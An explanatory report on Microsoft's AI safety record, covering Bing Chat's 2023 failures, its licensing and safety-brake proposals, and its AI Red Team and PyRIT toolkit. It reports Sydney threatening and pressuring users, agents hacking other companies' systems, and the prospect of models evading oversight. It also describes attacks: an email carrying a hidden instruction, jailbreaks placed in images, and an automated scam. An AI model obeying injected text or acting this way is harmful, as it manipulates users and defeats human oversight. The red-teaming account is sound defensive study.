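Microsoft raised the limits to 10 turns per session and 120 per day on 8 March, as Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) reported. By 25 March the limits were 20 and 200, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023), four times the original cap set five weeks earlier. Microsoft had first linked the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions, so by allowing 20 it must have been relying on its other repairs. Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president who announced the increase to 10, cited "steady progress with quality of experience" but gave no measurements.

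### Why the tests missed it

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the vast majority of conversations in testing were shorter and more focused than his, and that the length and range of Roose's conversation may have contributed to the odd replies. LAist reported that Microsoft had not expected people to talk to the chatbot for hours.

Long conversations were rare among the public too. According to Microsoft's data, about 1 per cent of chats had 50 or more messages. Fortune (2023) reported that more than a million users tried the preview in its first two weeks. If each had held just one conversation, 1 per cent would be more than 10,000 conversations. The share of chats at risk was presumably larger, because 15 questions and their replies come to only 30 messages.

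The testers were also looking mainly for harmful content. According to a New York Times report that SupplyChainBrain reprinted, much of the chatbot's training had focused on protecting against harmful responses, and some of those protections worked. The filter removed the message about viruses and nuclear codes but not the declarations of love. A classifier that checks for violence, hate or illegal activity would find nothing to flag in "You're married, but you love me." The message was objectionable because the chatbot kept returning to the subject when Roose tried to change it.

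To catch this, a tester has to judge the chatbot's conduct over a whole conversation, such as whether it drops a subject when the user tries to move on, or turns hostile when someone corrects it. Microsoft's measurement procedure could have run such a test, since it simulated and labelled entire conversations, but its templates were for conversations that might end in harmful content. Disclosing that the chatbot was a machine did not help much either, since Roose and O'Brien both knew this and were still unsettled.

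Microsoft could have noticed the gap earlier, when it listed intended and unsupported uses in the Impact Assessment. Bing's intended uses were finding and summarising information and creating content. In its post of 15 February, Microsoft acknowledged that people were also using chat for "social entertainment", which it "didn't fully envision". This is surprising, because ChatGPT had been public since November and millions of people were already chatting with it about anything they liked. If the team had listed idle or intimate conversation as an unsupported use, someone would have had a reason to test it at length.

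Conversation length doesn't explain all the failures, though. The *Avatar* quarrel started with a request for cinema times, and the threats to von Hagen seem to have come soon after he asked about himself. His tweets about the leaked rules were on the web by then, and they probably reached the model as search results, alongside instructions to keep those rules secret. A cap on turns doesn't address this, whereas the tags Microsoft added in March are a more direct remedy because they separate the material the model reads from the instructions it is supposed to follow.

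Scott's claim that no lab could have found such problems is hard to accept, because several people who did not know each other ran into them within about a week, and Roose did so in one evening. The New York Times noted that researchers already knew chatbots could start behaving strangely, and users in India had complained about the same behaviour in November. A lab could have held a few dozen long conversations with the chatbot before launch, even if it could not have anticipated every one.

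### OpenAI's warning

OpenAI had reportedly anticipated some of this. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft early that year to move more slowly in putting GPT-4 into Bing. According to a news agency's summary in Lokmat Times, *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), OpenAI's staff saw a risk in releasing a chatbot built on an unreleased version of GPT-4 that had not been trained further, and warned that it would take time to minimise inaccurate or strange replies. Microsoft went ahead, and TheWrap blamed the company in its headline, *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*.

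The Journal's sources were unnamed, and they spoke after the warning had come true, when people at OpenAI had a reason to say they had given it. Microsoft and OpenAI were also competitors by then. Some Microsoft employees had worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from Bing, while others thought Bing could learn from how the public used ChatGPT. Still, the reported warning described the kind of failure that occurred. If the report is right, Microsoft knew before the launch that strange replies were likely, even if nobody had predicted that some would be declarations of love.

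The warning is compatible with the joint approval that Microsoft's spokesperson described. OpenAI's representatives could have approved the release while their colleagues advised delay, or approved it with misgivings. The advice did not bind Microsoft. The Journal also reported that only a select few teams at Microsoft could see the model's inner workings. The other teams could use filters, instructions and limits on use, but had to wait for further training.

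### The ethics and society team

Microsoft closed its ethics and society team on 6 March, while it was still loosening the cap. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* first reported the closure. The team helped designers apply the company's principles to products, and it had invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to get them to imagine possible harms. It had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven.

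Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting that followed the reorganisation, in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that Scott and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were putting very high pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined, but said the team was evolving rather than going away, with more of the work moving into product teams. Most of the team's members transferred elsewhere in the company.

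Microsoft replied to Platformer that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over the previous six years, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. It thanked the ethics and society team for its "trailblazing work". Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, took the reply to mean that the product teams now had enough responsible AI staff of their own.

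The closure came a month after the launch, so it cannot have caused the failure. The October cut might have contributed, because it came between the first tests of GPT-4 and the preview, and the team had recently been working on the risks of adding OpenAI's technology to Microsoft's products. But Platformer does not report that the team examined Bing Chat or asked to.

Bing Image Creator better indicates how much influence the team had. Microsoft released this text-to-image tool in a handful of countries in October 2022. The team had warned in a memo that the tool could imitate living artists almost perfectly from a prompt containing little more than the artist's name. It suggested blocking such names and creating a marketplace for the artists' own work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's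 concerns.

Both accounts can be true if Microsoft made smaller changes than the team wanted. Moving specialists into product teams is reasonable because they see the design early, but it also means they work for the managers who have to ship the product. Montgomery's recording shows how strongly those managers felt the pressure to ship.

### A failed review or a successful preview

Microsoft argues that the preview worked as intended because the company released Bing to a limited group, found a fault and had a fix in place ten days after the launch. Brad Smith, its president, told CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT* that his reaction was "We better fix this right away", and that the engineers did. When it announced new Bing features in May 2023, Microsoft (2023) wrote that real-world testing had been "critical to our success". The fix was simple, most feedback was positive,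 and the best-known victims were journalists and researchers who had deliberately tested the product's limits.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, disagreed, telling NPR in a report carried by LAist that this was not a responsible way to release a product to so many people. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, told Time that Sydney was a "warning shot", a system with access to the internet that was threatening its users in ways its makers did not understand. Windows Central concluded from the Indian complaints that Microsoft had been either ignorant of its chatbot's behaviour or negligent in releasing it.

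The pre-release review failed because it was meant to find harms before users did, and it missed one that was easy to find. The limited preview reduced the damage, but less than the word "limited" suggests. Microsoft began with a few thousand users and planned to reach millions by the end of the month. On 22 February, five days after imposing the cap, it extended the chatbot to its phone apps. Outsiders also did much of the detecting. Microsoft's post of 15 February shows that the company had noticed the long sessions, but it was still treating them as a rare problem of tone and considering a button to restart the chat. It imposed the cap only after Roose's column appeared.

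A more careful preview would have started with a limit of 5 turns per conversation and raised it to 20 as the evidence allowed. Microsoft took this approach from 17 February, and there is no obvious reason why it couldn't have done so from 7 February. It would have learned nearly as much, and Roose's conversation would have ended before the chatbot told him it loved him.

### What Microsoft changed, and what the 2025 framework would have caught

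By April, Microsoft had added "conversational drift" to the list of harms it was working to reduce, and was using the turn limit to address it. It was also extending its measurements as the preview and red teaming revealed new issues, and it repeated them whenever the product or its safeguards changed. Red teamers from different regions kept attacking Bing after the release, and Microsoft added their findings to the data it used to improve the product. The May post shows that the company still believed in public testing. Later in 2023 it formalised internal requirements for generative AI, but nothing it has published ties them specifically to Sydney.

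Testing for the three capabilities in the 2025 framework would not have caught this failure. GPT-4 was among the most capable models of its day, so the framework's first screen might well have flagged it for closer study. Testers would then have checked whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, or do expert work on its own. Sydney wrote about wanting to make viruses and steal codes, but expressing those wishes is no evidence that it could carry them out. The testers could have correctly rated the model low on all three capabilities, and it would still have told Roose to leave his wife.

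Microsoft wrote the framework for threats to national security and public safety, so it doesn't cover a chatbot conversation that left a columnist unable to sleep. Failures like Sydney's still fall under the Responsible AI Standard, which already applied to Bing in February 2023 and listed psychological injury as grounds for a Sensitive Uses review. In 2026, Microsoft added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks, which is closer to what happened to Roose. But a rating of how well a model can manipulate people doesn't show whether a chatbot will start doing so unprompted an hour into a conversation.

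## The 2023 proposal for licences and safety brakes

In May 2023, three months after it launched Bing Chat, Microsoft proposed that governments license the most capable AI models and the data centres that run them. It also wanted laws requiring "safety brakes" in AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Congress has not created such a licence. Microsoft has since written its own Frontier Governance Framework, which covers some of the same issues, but no regulator oversees it.

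Microsoft published the proposal on 25 May in *Governing AI* (2023). Sam Altman had asked Congress for a licensing system the week before, and Microsoft endorsed his request. The company conceded that, despite rigorous testing, it had sometimes learned the limits of a model's abilities only through controlled releases to users. It concluded that society should not rely on "good judgment and self-restraint alone".

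The blueprint has five points:

1. Build on existing government work, especially the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Companies selling the US government AI for important decisions about people would have to declare that they follow it.
2. Require safety brakes for AI that controls critical infrastructure.
3. Assign different legal duties to those who make applications, models and data centres. Existing law would mostly suffice for applications, while the most capable models and their data centres would need licences.
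4. Make AI more transparent, and give academics and nonprofits access to computing power.
5. Use AI in partnerships between governments and companies to deal with the problems that new technology brings.

### Safety brakes

Microsoft took the idea of a safety brake from elevators. In 1854 Elisha Otis cut the cable holding his elevator above a crowd in New York, and the brake stopped it from falling. Building codes later required such brakes.

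Governments would decide which AI systems need a brake. Microsoft suggested starting with systems that meet four conditions:

- they make decisions or take actions that affect large networks;
- they process or direct physical inputs and outputs;
- they operate at least partly on their own;
- their failure could cause large-scale physical, economic or environmental harm.

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, communications and emergency services, but most AI used in them would not need a safety brake. A power company's customer service chatbot would be exempt, but a system that reroutes electricity across a region without waiting for an engineer's approval would probably need one.

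The developer would have to design the system to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or shut down if it behaved in unintended ways. The power company would have to test the whole system and each component in the setting where it planned to use them. Smith (2023) told a Senate subcommittee that September, in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, that operators should also have to repeat the tests periodically and prove that they can work the brakes. The system would also have to run in a licensed data centre, whose operator could intervene if the application's controls failed.

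Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) described the aim of safety brakes as a quick return to human control. A power grid must keep matching supply to demand after its AI controller is switched off, so engineers have to be ready to take over. Microsoft acknowledged the need for training by comparing the engineers to school bus drivers, who learn to use an emergency brake. It did not propose how often engineers should practise or how quickly they should be able to take control.

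The elevator is also an easy case, because Otis's brake had to respond to only one event, a broken cable. An AI controller can go wrong in ways that look like normal operation, and a brake doesn't help until a person or a monitoring system detects the fault.

Microsoft acknowledged a harder problem, that a very capable system might override its brakes or anticipate how people would respond. It answered that the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found them unable to evade human oversight. That answer held only for the models of 2023. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which their AI agents hacked other companies' systems. These incidents make it hard to rely on models being too weak to cause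 trouble, though they did not involve brakes on a power grid. The second brake, in the data centre, is a better answer because its operator can cut off the computing power from outside the application.

### Licences for models and data centres

Microsoft wanted a new agency to license a "small but important" class of highly capable models. A company planning a large training run would notify the regulator in advance. The company would assess the model for dangerous or unexpected capabilities, and internal and external experts would test it at several checkpoints before release. The conditions of release would depend on the risk and on how well users, regulators and others could manage the remaining risk. The company would keep monitoring the model after release.

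Large data centres are easier for a regulator to find than training runs, so Microsoft also proposed a licence for data centre operators, with requirements for cybersecurity, physical security, safety design and possibly compliance with export controls. Operators would exchange intelligence about threats with developers and the regulator. They might also have to report computing use that looked like a large training run, so that the regulator could investigate.

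Under the proposal, a developer could use only licensed data centres, whose operators could check that the developer had its own licence. Microsoft called the developer's duty "know your cloud" and grouped it with two others under the name KY3C, after the "know your customer" rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. Microsoft's version of "know your customer" would require companies to identify who was using a powerful model, at least for sensitive purposes. "Know your content" would require labels on AI-generated images and video.

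Smith (2023) presented the plan to a European audience in June in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, and Microsoft repeated the proposals for brakes and licences in an Indian edition, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for India*. In his Senate testimony, Smith backed a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that included licensing by an independent oversight body. He also wanted countries to accept each other's safety evaluations, as they do for aircraft.

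Microsoft did not specify how much computation would trigger a licence, how much notice would be required before training, or what test result would stop a release.

### Arguments for and against licensing

The first argument for licensing is that a developer that discovers a dangerous capability only after release may be too late to contain it, particularly if someone has copied the weights, which Microsoft called "trivial" to move across borders. Voluntary promises also bind only the companies willing to make them, and Microsoft warned that some developers would underestimate the dangers or use AI as a weapon. A licence could also relieve competitive pressure, because a waiting period is easier to accept when rivals have to wait too. The managers who rushed OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products in 2022 were worried about falling behind.

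But licences can protect the companies that already have them. Large companies can afford lawyers, testers and secure buildings more easily than new ones. Microsoft would also have gained because it rents out the kind of data centre that developers would have to use. It offered to help governments set the threshold and write the requirements, so the regulated companies would have had a large say in who else could compete with them.

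Microsoft replied that the rules would cover only a few frontier models, and that anyone who met the standards, including a developer or a power company, could run a licensed data centre. This is a fair answer for small companies, which could not afford a frontier training run anyway. It is less convincing for a company just below the frontier, which would have to pay for compliance when it became a serious competitor. Whether the plan was self-serving depends mostly on where the threshold would have been.

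Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are a more serious difficulty. Their developers can test them before release, but afterwards can't identify every user, keep the models in licensed data centres or ensure that they stay under human control. Taken literally, Microsoft's conditions would have prohibited the open release of any model above the threshold. Smith told the senators that the effect on open-source models needed deep consideration, but did not offer an exemption. A prohibition is defensible for a model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon, because nobody can recall the model after release, but it would be excessive for a model that is merely large.

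That makes the threshold more important. Microsoft acknowledged that a threshold based on training compute would probably not last, and suggested starting with compute and replacing it "in short order" with a test of dangerous capabilities. A threshold set around GPT-4's level in 2023 would now cover many ordinary models, including freely downloadable ones.

A capability test cannot fully replace compute as a criterion, though. Developers would have to notify the regulator before training, when there is no model to test and planned compute is one of the few things they know. The sensible arrangement is to use compute to determine who must notify and test, then use the test results to set restrictions. Microsoft's proposal is compatible with this, but the company did not say so explicitly.

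Finally, how well licensing works depends on the agency that grants the licences. An agency without its own experts would rely on the companies to explain their models, and might approve whatever they recommended. Microsoft wanted agencies to have more money, staff and expertise, and wanted the regulator to work closely with licensees. Working closely would help the agency learn, but it would also give the companies more chances to influence it.

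Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is some evidence that a state can acquire the expertise. ITPro's *Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules* reports that Smith said in October 2026 that most people he knew in the technology sector would name the UK as the leader in this field. The article also reports that President Trump had recently called on developers to stop sharing unreleased systems with the institute, and that Anthropic then withheld its newest model. Trump has reportedly reversed the ban. Expert staff can do little without access to the models, and a licence could legally require developers to provide it in the country that issued the licence.

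On balance, the objections are strong reasons to keep licensing narrow and to give the regulator its own testers. They are weaker reasons to leave release decisions entirely to developers, who have the same conflict of interest and lack a regulator's duty to the public.

### The July 2023 commitments

Two months after the blueprint, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect against hackers and insiders, and let outsiders report vulnerabilities. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish the capabilities and limits of their systems, and study the risks to society.

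Smith said these commitments applied to models more capable than GPT-4 and other models already released, so they did not cover the model in Bing Chat.

Microsoft endorsed all of them and added others, as Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) announced. The full list, which Microsoft (2023) published as *Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation*, has 14 pledges. Several would change how Microsoft itself works:

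- It would write a safety plan before it began training a highly capable model.
- Experts from outside the company would red-team any such model before release, including for dangerous capabilities.
- For high-risk applications, the red team would be independent of the product team.
- If Microsoft built a system that used a highly capable model to control critical infrastructure, it would include safety brakes.
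- It would adopt NIST's risk framework across the company and confirm this in contracts with customers.
- It would publish a transparency report every year.

In three of the 14 pledges, Microsoft promises only to support measures that governments would have to create: a licensing system, wider "know your customer" rules, and a public register of high-risk AI systems. These pledges are difficult to break, because Microsoft can say that it supported licensing even though no licence resulted. By contrast, anyone can check whether it publishes an annual report. The brake pledge applies only to systems that Microsoft builds, so it would not bind a customer who used a model on Azure to run a water system.

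### Microsoft's position since 2023

Microsoft signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025, while Meta refused to sign. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code does not create a licence, but the Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model passes a compute threshold, which is close to the blueprint's notice of training.

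Microsoft's record in the United States is less consistent with the blueprint. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate rejected the ban almost unanimously. A company can want federal rules and still object to 50 different sets of state rules, but the ban would have restrained the states without creating a federal licence or anything similar.

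California and New York then passed frontier AI laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It is unclear whether Microsoft supported either law. The ban its lobbyists reportedly sought would probably have blocked both, at least in part. Smith's more recent statements concern national and global rules.

In July 2026 Smith complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules, after abrupt export-control moves affecting Anthropic and OpenAI (Stan, 2026, *Brad Smith: the US regulates AI with no clear rules*). A licensing law could have addressed this complaint by setting out its conditions in advance. But the episode also supports the case against licensing, because it shows how abruptly a government can use its power over AI companies.

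Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the lunch where the executives agreed on it, but Microsoft did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. ITPro's report from mid-October lists the same signatories.

The accord calls for companies to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It has no penalties or timetable. Microsoft already has internal controls and reports to a board committee, so the outside auditor would probably have been the largest change.

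Smith praised the accord but called voluntary pledges "necessary" and "no longer sufficient", according to The News International's *Microsoft president reveals a surprising gap in AI regulation*. His reason, which Microsoft had also given in 2023, was that the less responsible companies are the ones to worry about. That reason doesn't explain why Microsoft stayed out of the accord, since a company can sign a pledge and also ask for a law.

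Brad Smith made his own proposals in a BBC interview, which Constantin (2026) covered on 13 October in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*. "Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI," he said. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*, reports that he wants global regulation with an emergency brake for developers. ITPro adds that he wants a legal requirement for companies to report incidents and inform the victims, and independent government bodies to evaluate new AI technology. When asked about timing, he pointed to models that endanger the world's cybersecurity and said "the moment has arrived", according to Engadget's *Microsoft's president says AI is less regulated than a carton of milk*.

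The safety brake has become broader since 2023, when Microsoft proposed it only for AI in critical infrastructure. Microsoft seems to put less emphasis on the licence now. In ITPro's account, Smith asks for government evaluation but not for a power to refuse release. An evaluator without that power can warn the public and embarrass a company, but the company still decides whether to go ahead with the release.

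### The blueprint and the framework compared

Microsoft's framework of February 2025 overlaps with the proposed licence most in testing and least in outside control.

| Duty | Licence proposed in 2023 | Microsoft's 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which models count | Government sets the threshold, with advice from developers | Microsoft sets it; 10^26 FLOP is one trigger |
| Notice of training | Developer notifies a regulator before a large run | No such duty |
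| Risk assessment | Dangerous or unexpected capabilities, with details left open | A first screen, then a rating from low to critical on three capabilities |
| Testing before release | Experts inside and outside the company, at several checkpoints | Microsoft's own assessment, with outside experts where appropriate |
| Permission to release | Depends on a licence | Microsoft's executives decide |
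| Security | A condition of the data centre's licence | Microsoft applies stronger protection to riskier models |
| Customer checks | Required for some sensitive uses | Early release to trusted users is one possible safeguard |
| Monitoring after release | Required | Microsoft monitors for misuse |
| Safety brakes | Required for designated infrastructure systems | No equivalent; the July 2023 pledge covers systems Microsoft builds |
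| Enforcement | A regulator | Microsoft's own management |

In 2023 Microsoft left the definition of a dangerous capability to further research. Two years later, its framework named three such capabilities and described levels of risk for each. A regulator could have used that work to write the conditions of a licence.

Some of the other differences exist because a company can't do everything alone. If Microsoft demanded identification from every user of a powerful model, customers who objected could move to another cloud. It also can't give itself an independent regulator. But Microsoft did not need a law to notify a government body before a large training run, or to make outside testing compulsory for every frontier model it builds. It had already promised outside testing in July 2023, but the framework commits to it only "where appropriate".

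## The AI Red Team and its lessons from testing products

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018 to attack the company's own AI before outsiders do. The team tests the riskiest products and models before release, and it carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Most of its published work concerns ordinary product failures, such as leaked data and harmful replies, and much less concerns the weapons and cyberattack capabilities that the Frontier Governance Framework covers.

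### The team and its place in the company

The team grew out of Microsoft's security red teams. Team members Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues describe its work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). At first the team looked for conventional security flaws and for inputs that fool older machine-learning models. Once Microsoft began building products on language models, the team also had to look for hate speech, violence, self-harm and child abuse content. It defines these categories with the Office of Responsible AI. It is also working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress.

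Microsoft sends its highest-risk systems and models to the central AI Red Team, and product teams red-team their own work using the central team's tools and guidance. In 2024 the central team tested every flagship model that Microsoft added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every Phi model it released. The team can also take part in a Sensitive Uses review. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, went through such a review because it can act on a user's behalf. The reviewers worked with the red team to identify the agent's main risks, including jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in outside content.

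The red team operates independently of the product teams, as Microsoft promised in July 2023 for high-risk applications. Its independence is limited because the testers are Microsoft employees and only identify risks. Product teams develop the fixes, so a finding makes a product safer only if the product team acts on it.

The workload has grown quickly. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out over 80 operations covering more than 100 products. It ran 67 operations in 2024 alone, and Microsoft reports about one and a half times as many in 2025. These counts don't show how many serious failures the testers found or how many Microsoft fixed.

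### How the team describes an attack

The team breaks each attack down into five parts. Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate them with an assistant that summarises a user's emails:

- **System:** the product under test, in this case the email assistant.
- **Actor:** the person the testers imitate, in this case a scammer.
- **Tactics, techniques and procedures:** the stages and methods of the attack. The scammer sends an email containing a hidden instruction to the assistant.
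- **Weakness:** the flaw that makes the attack possible. Language models often struggle to distinguish their instructions from the material they are processing.
- **Impact:** the resulting harm. The assistant shows the user a malicious link, which could steal data or install malware.

Testers imitate attackers, but also ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. The paper considers an accidental failure probably worse than the same failure under attack. Testers first choose a harmful impact and then look for ways to cause it, which makes it easier to find failures that matter outside the lab.

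### Eight lessons

Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from the operations:

1. **Understand what the system can do and where people will use it.** A small model that can't read encoded text doesn't need testing with encoded attacks. The same model poses more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction.
2. **Simple attacks often work.** Researchers have developed attacks that calculate how each change to an input affects the model, but these usually require full access to it. Real attackers tend to use cheaper methods, and they often target the surrounding software as well as the model.
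3. **Red teaming is not benchmarking.** A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models on harms that people already know about. Red teamers can look for new harms and for ones specific to a product.
4. **Automation helps cover more ground.** There are too many possible attacks to try by hand, especially since testers have to repeat each one.
5. **People remain essential.** A model can recognise explicit sexual content, but judging an answer about medicine or chemical weapons takes a specialist. Testers also need to understand different cultures, and they need support because they see a lot of disturbing material.
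6. **Social harms are widespread but hard to measure.** Testers who get a harmful reply may not know why it happened or how likely it is to recur, and people can disagree about whether it is harmful at all.
7. **Language models amplify old security risks and add new ones.** An AI product can still have outdated software or leak passwords. The paper advises developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output.
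8. **The work is never finished.** Developers can make attacks more expensive through repeated rounds of testing and repair, but they cannot rule them out.

The eighth lesson rests partly on the theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Safety training makes such prompts harder to find but doesn't eliminate them. Microsoft therefore aims to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. That goal is sensible for preventing fraud but less reassuring for weapons, where an attacker may be willing to spend a great deal.

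### Three operations

One operation tested a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused requests for help with illegal activity when testers typed them, but often complied when testers put them inside an image. Its safety training evidently covered text better than images. The attack required no advanced mathematics, and someone testing only text input would have concluded that the model was fairly safe.

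In another operation, the team tested whether a state-of-the-art language model could run a telephone-style scam. They got the model to accept the task, told it about persuasion techniques, and then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that it could hold a spoken conversation. This proof of concept showed that someone could build an automated scammer from readily available parts. The paper does not report how often the system would fool people or how it compares with a human scammer.

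The third operation found a conventional security flaw in a video-processing product, which used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. A specially crafted file could have given an attacker access to the service's internal resources. The product team updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. Evaluating the model alone would have missed the flaw, which is a good reason to test the whole product.

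### What PyRIT automates

The team uses a toolkit called PyRIT, short for Python Risk Identification Toolkit, which began as a set of one-off scripts. Microsoft released it in February 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, describe six components:

- **datasets** of prompts and templates;
- **converters** that translate, rephrase or encode a prompt, or turn it into an image or audio;
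- **targets**, which are usually the models under test;
- **scorers** that judge the replies, using fixed rules or another model;
- **memory**, which records every exchange, including the prompt before and after conversion;
- **orchestrators**, which combine the other components into an attack.

An orchestrator can send one prompt and score the reply, or it can have a second model hold a conversation and adjust its approach after each answer. In a demonstration, GPT-4o used PyRIT to attack Gandalf, a public game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. The model passed the first four of ten increasingly difficult levels.

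PyRIT automates much of the repetitive work, but people still have to decide which harms to look for and check the results that require expertise to judge. In April 2025 Microsoft added PyRIT to Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, so that customers could test their own systems. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can use PyRIT too. Lopez Munoz and colleagues say it contributed to more than 100 operations, although the red team counted just over 80 at about the same time. The larger figure may be a count of products.

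### Finding failures and counting them

Red teaming shows that a product can fail. Measurement estimates how often it does, which helps developers decide what to fix first and check whether a fix has worked. Microsoft's measurement teams still have one model play the user and another label the conversations, as they did for Bing Chat.

The two can overlap. To test an image generator for gender bias, the red team wrote prompts that mentioned people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their gender. The testers ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand, because a single image could not have revealed a pattern.

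Neither red teaming nor measurement can prove that a product is safe. If red teamers find nothing, they may have missed the conditions that cause failures, as Bing's testers did when they held few long conversations. Measurement results apply only to the kinds of prompts in the test. Even within those kinds, if 3,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no failures, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000, or 1,000 failures in a million conversations.

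In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a survey of research and industry practice, Feffer and Sinha (2024) consider red teaming valuable but argue that presenting it as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater". Microsoft's testers do not present it that way. The criticism applies more to a company that cites the number of its red-teaming operations as evidence that its products are safe.

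### Why the scores can mislead

Testers often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack works. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, six Microsoft researchers (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argue that people often use these rates to compare systems or attacks when the figures don't support the comparison.

One problem with comparing attack methods is that they may get different numbers of attempts. In a published comparison, one method scored 89 per cent and another 31 per cent, but the first had 392 attempts at each request and needed only one to work, while the second had a single attempt. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 392 works is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98 per cent.

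The researchers also sent unmodified harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its replies set to be very random. They got at least one harmful answer to 83 per cent of the requests. The best specialised attack in an earlier study had scored 88 per cent, though with a different judge. Much of the apparent power of such attacks may come from repeated attempts.

The requests in a test set may not be harmful. One set included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. In the set's category for political activities, the researchers found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model could therefore score badly on such a test by giving helpful answers to harmless requests.

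The judge, often another model, also makes mistakes. If α is the true share of successful attacks, the expected score is:

expected score = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

The true positive rate is the share of successful attacks that the judge flags, and the false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it flags. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against both system A and system B. On A, the judge flags 76 per cent of the successes and 16 per cent of the failures, so A scores 0.46. On B, it flags 90 per cent and 30 per cent, so B scores 0.60. The judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each system, yet B looks less safe. Running more tests would not correct this, because the error is systematic.

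Developers usually check an LLM judge by comparing its ratings with human ones. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, found that this check can be unreliable when reasonable people disagree. It makes each rater choose one answer, even if two are defensible, and then combines the ratings into a single "correct" label. In a test of five commercial models rating text for toxicity, the judge ranked best by the usual check performed 34 per cent worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for more than one reasonable answer.

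Microsoft's measurements are open to this criticism because the company checks its model judges against human labels. The problem is probably small for clear-cut failures, such as revealing a password, and larger for contested ones, such as stereotyping. In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft acknowledges that common methods can lead to "unreliable conclusions about system safety", yet it also reports that Copilot Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" to several risks, including jailbreaks. It doesn't say what it compared Cowork with, or give the number of attempts or the judge's error rates. Without these details, the result is weak evidence that Cowork is safer than another agent.

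The criticism doesn't apply to individual discoveries. If a tester gets a product to leak a private file, the leak is real whatever the overall success rate. For scores, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining success precisely, using requests that are actually harmful and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system. In 2026 Microsoft released ASSERT, an open-source tool that turns written descriptions of how a system should behave into repeatable tests. ASSERT should help developers define success, but they will still have to check the judge's accuracy.

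### Testers from outside Microsoft

Microsoft also pays for or arranges outside help. In the year to mid-2026, it worked with ten firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming. It worked with another eight firms and government institutes on severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

In May 2026, Microsoft announced agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. The two government bodies will help test its frontier models and safeguards, according to *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026). The US work includes shared methods and datasets for adversarial testing. The UK work covers high-risk capabilities, the safeguards against them, and how chatbots interact with users in sensitive situations.

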